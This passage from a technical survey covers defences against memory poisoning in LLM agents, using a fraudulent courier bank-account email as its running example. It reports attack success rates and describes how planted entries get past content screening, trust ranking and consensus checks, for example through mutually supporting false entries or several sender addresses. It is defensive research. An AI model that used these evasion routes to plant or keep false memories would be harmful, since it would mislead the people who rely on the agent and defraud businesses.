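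The second and third steps follow *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, which recommends precise limits on what an agent may store, a record of where each entry came from, and the option to quarantine entries from untrusted sources.

Independence is essential to the fourth step. Zahn and Chana give a formula for the confidence in a claim that several sources support, where $c_p$ is the confidence from source $p$:

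$$C = 1 - \prod_p (1 - c_p)$$

Three sources with a reliability of 0.9 each give a combined reliability of 1 − 0.1³ = 0.999, but only if their errors are independent. If a fraudster wrote an email, a web page and an invoice with the same false account number, the second and third add no evidence. The system should count sources by who controls them, and an unfamiliar website shouldn't count as confirmation of an unfamiliar email.

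### The policy applied to the supplier and the courier

The next table compares this policy with SAGE at a threshold of 0.10, assuming the store already covers the paper supplier but not the courier.

| Claim in an email | SAGE | Five-step policy |
|---|---|---|
| False new account for the paper supplier | Drops it as a duplicate | Quarantines it and asks the bookkeeper |
| Genuine new account for the paper supplier | Drops it as a duplicate | Quarantines it and stores it after confirmation |
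| False account for the new courier | Stores it | Quarantines it and asks the bookkeeper |
| The courier's opening hours | Stores them | Stores them with their source |

The agent refers every claimed change of account to the bookkeeper and doesn't use it for payments until the bookkeeper has checked it, because the policy can't separate genuine changes from false ones. The agent should show the bookkeeper the sender's address, the original sentence and any account number already on file. The bookkeeper should then call the supplier on a number the firm already had, because a fraudster may also have put a false phone number in the email.

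This can still fail. The bookkeeper might approve the change without calling, or the fraudster might have taken over the supplier's real mailbox. In the second case, the message passes the source check because the firm has trusted that sender for 20 years, and only the fifth step can stop the fraud.

### Costs and lost news

Suppose outsiders send the firm's agent 1,000 new claims in a year, of which 5 are planted. A check that stops 80% of planted claims and 5% of true ones would hold back 4 planted claims and about 50 true ones. If the system deleted everything it held back, the firm would lose about 12 true claims for each planted claim it avoided.

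Quarantine reduces this loss because the claims stay available. If the courier's real account number is still unconfirmed when the first invoice comes, the agent can ask about it then. But some true claims will leave quarantine late, and others will never leave because nobody answers the question. If 40 of the 1,000 claims concern payments or access, the bookkeeper gets a question about every nine days, which seems bearable. If the agent asked about all 1,000, the bookkeeper would probably get into the habit of approving everything.

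The policy also reduces the computational savings that make a novelty gate attractive. SAGE drops near-duplicates without calling a language model, while this policy has to compare them with stored entries in case a few changed digits matter.

*The Price of Safety* (Bhowmik, 2026) measured how such checks affect an agent when nobody is attacking, using five LoCoMo dialogues and three runs of each test. A language model that screened every message before storage blocked 9 of 2,250, the same three in each run. It increased token use by 1.5% and had no detectable effect on accuracy, though the test could have missed a change of a few points. A list of suspicious phrases matched no messages. These results are encouraging, but the dialogues are friendly conversations that rarely mention things like a change of bank account, so a business inbox would probably set off more false alarms.

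Bhowmik also tested a rule that blocks any text that doesn't come from the user. It never blocked anything, because LoCoMo doesn't record where messages come from and the system assumed that they all came from the user. A source check with that default gives no protection, so the second step treats a missing source as untrusted.

### Which steps have evidence behind them

Nobody has tested the five steps together, and the evidence for the separate steps is uneven.

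| Step | Closest evidence | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty for priority only | Novelty alone gave 58% accuracy in Zahn and Chana's test | A test of novelty as a way to order candidates |
| Source and kind of claim | AM-Sentry's strictest policy let in 15% of planted emails with three models | Attackers who know the rules |
| Quarantine | Zahn and Chana's archive keeps rejected entries available | Any test of quarantine against an attack |
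| Independent confirmation | A simulation by Zahn and Chana | Sources that an attacker controls |
| Asking the user | In the MemGhost tests, requiring an account of the agent's actions exposed most hidden writes with GPT-5.4 | How often users give the right answer |

The check is probably weak against claims split into pieces, because each piece could pass as a routine fact from an outsider and the second step would store it. Grouping claims by sender and examining each group together should make a split claim easier to recognise, but an attacker could respond by using several addresses. Nobody has measured how much grouping would help.

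## Checking memories at recall and repairing the store

Even a careful write policy will let some false entries through. A system can still check an entry when the agent recalls it, limit what the agent may do based on it, and remove it once someone finds it is false.

### What a poisoned memory is still worth

In *Utility Under Attack*, Arulnidhi Karunanidhi measured how many correct answers survived an attack on an agent's memory. An attack success rate doesn't show this, because an agent that avoids the attacker's answer may still fail to give the right one. The test used LongMemEval, a benchmark that hides the evidence for each question in about 50 sessions of chat history. For each of 120 questions, a language model wrote three short exchanges that stated a false answer in ordinary words, such as the wrong number of playlists in a music app. These 360 exchanges made up 1.2% of the store.

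The attacker wrote each text once and never revised it to get past a defence, so a more persistent attacker would probably do better. But this attacker also knew the questions in advance and reused their wording.

Correct answers fell from 85.0% to 30.0%, and a false text ranked first for every question. The system's content screening rejected none of the 360 texts. A filter that examines only the text cannot detect that a number in it is wrong. The screening did better against other attacks. In a separate test, with a language model as its last stage, it caught 83.2% of hidden instructions and wrongly flagged 3.5% of harmless sentences that contained suspicious words. (The abstract pairs the 83.2% with a false alarm rate of 1.5%, but that rate belongs to a version that had no language model and caught only 62.0% of hidden instructions.)

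### Ranking by source

The system that Karunanidhi tested also favours trusted sources when it ranks memories at recall. Leaving out some smaller terms, the score is

$$\text{score} = w_s \cdot \text{similarity} + w_t \cdot \text{trust}$$

Trust is 0.7 for the user's own conversations and 0 for text from untrusted channels. An untrusted entry can therefore outrank a trusted one only if its similarity to the request is higher by more than $0.7\,w_t/w_s$. With the default weights of $w_s = 0.60$ for similarity and $w_t = 0.15$ for trust, this threshold is 0.175. The false texts were more similar by 0.32, so the ranking barely helped, and only 31.7% of answers were correct.

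Karunanidhi then changed the weights to 0.45 and 0.35, which raised the necessary lead to 0.544. The table shows the percentage of correct answers in three stores.

| Contents of the store | Source ignored | Higher trust weight |
|---|---|---|
| False texts are the only untrusted entries | 30.0 | 47.5 |
| False texts, and harmless untrusted entries that contain no answers | 31.7 | 70.0 |
| No false texts, but the answers are in untrusted entries | 85.8 | 4.2 |

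In the last store, the ranking withheld every entry that contained an answer, and the model mostly replied that it didn't know. The 70.0% also makes the ranking look better than it is, because the ranking removed irrelevant text along with the false texts.

The false account number for the new courier shows both problems. Its similarity to the payment request is 0.90, compared with 0.65 for the paper supplier's account and 0.50 for the note about Friday invoices. With the default weights, the false number ranks first. With the higher trust weight, it scores 0.41, behind the supplier's account at 0.54 and the note at 0.47. A retriever that returns two entries would then leave it out, but it would also leave out the courier's genuine number if that had come by email.

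Karunanidhi concludes that no weight can work, because any weight high enough to stop the attacker also excludes everything untrusted. Two settings are weak evidence for such a general claim, and neither requires a lead just above 0.32. Karunanidhi suggests limiting how many recalled entries can come from untrusted sources, instead of lowering their scores, but hasn't tested this. Such a limit would keep some outside information available but wouldn't show whether the courier's number was genuine.

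### Traces of coordination

Deshmukh and Das's *MemShield* looks for signs that several recalled entries belong to one attack. The first of its three tiers checks whether the entries share a writer, arrived in a burst or came from similar contexts, and flags clear cases without calling a language model. A model judges borderline batches, and clean batches go straight to the agent.

The judge comes with a guarantee about false alarms. The operator first collects $N$ harmless batches, has the judge score them, and sets the limit so that only a small share $\alpha$ of harmless batches should exceed it. If later harmless batches are of the same kind, the average chance of wrongly flagging one is at most

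$$\alpha + \frac{1}{N+1}$$

MemShield's guarantee limits the false-alarm rate to about 8.2%, which could come from, for example, a 5% target and 30 harmless batches. An agent that sent the judge 50 harmless batches a day could expect up to four false alarms. The guarantee doesn't cover missed attacks, and it can fail if the agent's ordinary work changes.

Deshmukh and Das tested 12 attacks on 48 combinations of models, retrievers and datasets. The median detection rate rose from 30% to 100%, with 67.8% fewer calls to the judge. The first tier made most of the detections, since the judge caught only 31% of poisoned entries with one model and none with another.

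These results depend on attacks that leave traces of coordination. A single email about the courier's account leaves only one entry, so there is no second entry to match it with by writer or date. An attacker could also avoid shared writers and dates by using several accounts and spreading the entries over a few weeks.

### Comparing related memories

A system can also compare the conclusions that different memories lead to. In *A-MemGuard* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025), the agent recalls four memories and reasons about the request from each one separately. The system reduces each line of reasoning to a chain of steps and discards any memory whose chain differs too much from the others. It saves the rejected chain as a "lesson" in a separate store and checks the agent's later plans against these lessons.

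If three memories of past invoices lead to the paper supplier's old account and one email leads to a new one, A-MemGuard would probably discard the email, even if the change were genuine. In the courier case, A-MemGuard has nothing to compare the memory with, because it is the only one on the subject.

Wei and colleagues report that A-MemGuard cut attack success by more than 95%, but the reduction was that large only at some stages of the attack. Against AgentPoison, success at the retrieval stage fell from 100% to at most 2.1% in a health-records agent, but the final harmful outcome still occurred in 6–36% of tests. In a question-answering agent, the rate of harmful outcomes fell from 28–54% to 18–43%. Against MINJA, it fell from about 67% to 23–26%. Without an attack, A-MemGuard changed the health-records agent's accuracy by +1.3 to −11.7 percentage points, depending on the model and retriever.

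In a later, less favourable test in *MemForm*, an adapted version of A-MemGuard lowered attack success by only 8.2 percentage points on average. Most of that reduction came from one class of attack, where success fell from 56.8% to 21.4%. In *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own*, Karamchandani, Nagasubramaniam and colleagues (2026) found that the comparison fails when an attacker plants several entries that support one another, because the false entries then become the majority.

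A novelty gate could weaken this defence further, because dropping repeats of correct facts leaves fewer memories to outweigh a false one. Nobody has tested the gate and the defence together.

The comparison is also slow because the agent has to reason from each memory every time it recalls a batch. *MIND* (2026) reports that its filter ran 70.4% faster than A-MemGuard.

A simpler filter uses a language model to judge each recalled memory. *When Agents Remember Too Much* describes one that discards a remembered instruction unless its source is trusted. Bhowmik also tested a recall filter with no attacks present. It dropped 2.2% of the memories it judged, and 14.9% of questions lost at least one memory. A reviewer checked a sample of 50 dropped memories and found a good reason in the text for dropping only 2. Accuracy didn't measurably change, perhaps because the agent recalled ten memories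 per question and could answer without one of them.

False alarms may do more harm in agents that use tools. Bhowmik cites a test in which false alarms from a prompt injection detector cut GPT-4o's success on ordinary tasks from 69.0% to 41.5%.

### Signs in a sequence of actions

Another approach looks at what the agent does rather than what its memories contain. If an attacker's address exists only in memory, the agent has to read that memory before it can send anything there. *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (Leong, 2026) tested whether this order of events can reveal attacks.

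In the main control tests, the agent could get the address only through a memory tool that logs each use. In all 289 successful attacks, it read the memory before sending. But many systems insert memories into the prompt automatically, without a tool call, so the log of the agent's actions shows no read. An operator can fix this by logging automatic retrievals too.

The more serious problem is that the pattern also appeared in 24.7–57.6% of harmless sessions, depending on the model. If one session in 100 were an attack, at most 3.85% of alarms would be real. A check for outside recipients flagged all 129 legitimate business emails to outsiders, and a rule that required both the pattern and an outside recipient still flagged 45%. Leong recommended the pattern as a first filter in an earlier version of the paper but has since withdrawn that advice.

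For the bookkeeper, this kind of alarm would go off whenever the agent paid an account it remembered. The log would be more useful after the fraud was discovered, because it could show which payments followed a read of the false entry.

### Limits on what a memory may authorise

None of these checks can reliably distinguish the courier's false account number from the genuine one, but a system can still let the agent mention the number while preventing it from paying that account. In *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, Louck (2026) proposes a rule of this kind, in which an entry's authority depends on the channel it came through and never on its wording. Entries from the user or a trusted tool can support an action, but entries from outside text can only appear in an answer, together with their source.

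The label stays with the information when the agent summarises it, and when a trusted tool repeats the false number from its input. *MemLineage* (2026) explains that the system needs to record this because a summary of hostile text can read exactly like a summary of harmless text.

Before a payment, a message or a change of settings, Louck's system checks the value that matters, such as the payee's account. If an untrusted memory suggested that value, the agent can go ahead only in one of two cases:

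- At least two independent trusted sources confirm the value.
- The user approves this particular action.

The approval covers one tool, one account and one amount, and it works only once, so nobody can substitute another account afterwards.

Louck tested the rule with eight models on tasks such as making payments, buying things, changing settings and sending data. No attack succeeded, even when it disguised the source through a summary, a trusted tool or several planted entries that agreed. Disguised attacks of this kind succeeded up to 68% of the time against other defences. Louck reports no loss of usefulness on legitimate tasks.

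For that last result, the legitimate tasks tested only whether outside information could lead to an action after trusted confirmation. The result doesn't count the user's time or tasks that stall because nobody confirms the information. The rule also depends on correct source labels, and it governs only the agent's own actions. If the agent shows the bookkeeper the false number and the bookkeeper types it into the bank's website, the rule can't stop the payment.

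Even so, this seems a better use of source information than ranking, because the agent could still answer questions from untrusted entries. The higher trust weight in Karunanidhi's test made that almost impossible.

### What remains after a repair

Suppose the real courier complains about an unpaid invoice, and the firm discovers the fraud. Someone then has to remove the false number from the agent's memory without damaging the rest. Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested this in *MemSecBench* with 310 cases and 24 combinations of agent, memory system and language model. The planted content entered memory in 84.2% of cases. The researchers then asked the agent in general terms to repair its memory, but didn't identify the false entry.

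The agents removed or neutralised the planted content in 86.3% of the poisoned cases, but they preserved all the sound memories they needed to keep in only 62.5%. They did both in 56.1% of cases, and in another 30.2% they dealt with the planted content but lost something sound. The table gives the percentage of fully successful repairs with GPT-5.5.

| Memory system | OpenClaw | Hermes |
|---|---|---|
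| The agent's own files | 87.5 | 51.2 |
| Mem0 | 86.0 | 62.0 |
| Mem0 with a graph | 86.7 | 35.0 |
| A-MEM | 93.3 | 24.0 |

A-MEM had the best result with one agent and the worst with the other, so the memory system alone is a poor predictor of how well a repair will go. The researchers ran each case once per combination and used a language model to judge most of the outcomes. The model's judgments matched those of human reviewers about 91% of the time.

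A real repair could be harder than the ones Chen and colleagues tested. They started each one from a copy of the memory as it stood just after the false content was planted, before it could influence later summaries or skills.

### Tracing copies and rolling back

Repair starts with finding the false entry and anything else from the same source. *memorywire* (2026) compares seven ways to clean a poisoned store. Deleting entries from untrusted sources did best, with a recovery score of 0.64, while content detectors scored 0.036, little better than doing nothing. Every automatic method failed when the planted instruction was part of an otherwise sound entry from a trusted source, so a person has to separate the instruction from the rest of the entry.

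The next step is to trace what the agent made from the false entry. *SkillJack* (2026) studies attacks in which the agent turns a poisoned record into a skill. According to *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), 80.0% of these attacks still worked after the researchers deleted the original records.

Zhao, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *MEMOREPAIR*, propose a repair procedure that relies on a record of which entries each summary or skill came from:

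1. The system lists everything that came directly or indirectly from the false entry.
2. It withdraws all of it from use before any repair starts.
3. It rebuilds the summaries and skills that still have enough sound material behind them.
4. It tests each rebuilt item and returns it to use only if it passes and everything it depends on has also passed.

Six ordinary memory systems left 69.8–94.3% of the affected entries in use. Zhao and colleagues' procedure left none, but this follows directly from its second step and assumes that the record of origins is complete. However, the procedure never restores much of the material it withdraws. After a deletion, it restored 22.4% of the items it tried to repair in one benchmark and 5.1% in another.

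The loss also depends on how much conversation the agent summarises in each memory. Lin and colleagues describe a system called LinEra, in which deleting a source also makes everything derived from it unreadable. Deleting 1% of the conversation turns erased 73.0% of the derived memories when the agent had summarised whole sessions, but 3.8% when it had summarised four turns at a time.

Rolling the whole store back to an earlier copy avoids the tracing, but it also removes every sound memory added since that date. Lin and colleagues point out that a rollback has to preserve later deletions, or it restores entries that someone had good reason to remove. Repairing the store also cannot recover money that the agent has already paid.

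The last step is to test the agent again, because an empty search result doesn't prove the repair worked. *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (2026) describes an agent that had recorded the wrong label for a button in three memories. Some repair methods deleted all three, but the agent still produced the wrong label. It gave the right one only after the system reran the steps the error had affected. The firm should ask the agent in several different wordings to prepare a payment to the courier, and check that the paper supplier's genuine account still comes up.

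### Expiry, and a record of rejected entries

An expiry date limits how long an undiscovered entry can do harm. Chen and colleagues give the example of a supplier document with payment instructions that are valid only until 30 June. If the agent saves the account but not the date, it treats a temporary arrangement as permanent and sends a July payment to the wrong account.

A 30-day expiry on unconfirmed payment details would also have stopped the fraud against the paper supplier's customer, because the payment came six weeks after the email. But the fraudster could send the email closer to the payment date. Genuine account numbers can also stay valid for years, so the system should seek new confirmation of an expired entry rather than delete it automatically. Recalling an entry shouldn't delay its expiry. Lin and colleagues warn that systems which keep the most-used entries may preserve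 hostile ones and discard sound ones.

Deleting a false entry creates a problem for a novelty gate because the store no longer covers the subject. A second copy of the courier email would be as new to SAGE as the first, so SAGE would store the false number again.

A separate record of rejected and replaced entries would let the system recognise the second email. The record should keep each claim, its source and the reason for the rejection, and ordinary searches should exclude it. If a new claim matches one in the record, the system should send it to the bookkeeper for review rather than reject it automatically, because the courier's genuine number would look almost identical to the false one. Like Zahn and Chana's archive, the record would also let the firm restore an entry that it rejected by mistake.

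A-MemGuard's lessons are the closest tested example, although they record faulty reasoning rather than false facts. In one health-records test, removing the lessons raised attack success from 36.2% to 40.6% and cut accuracy from 63.8% to 38.3%. When the agent consulted eight lessons at a time instead of four, attack success fell to 17.0%, but accuracy also fell, to 46.8%.
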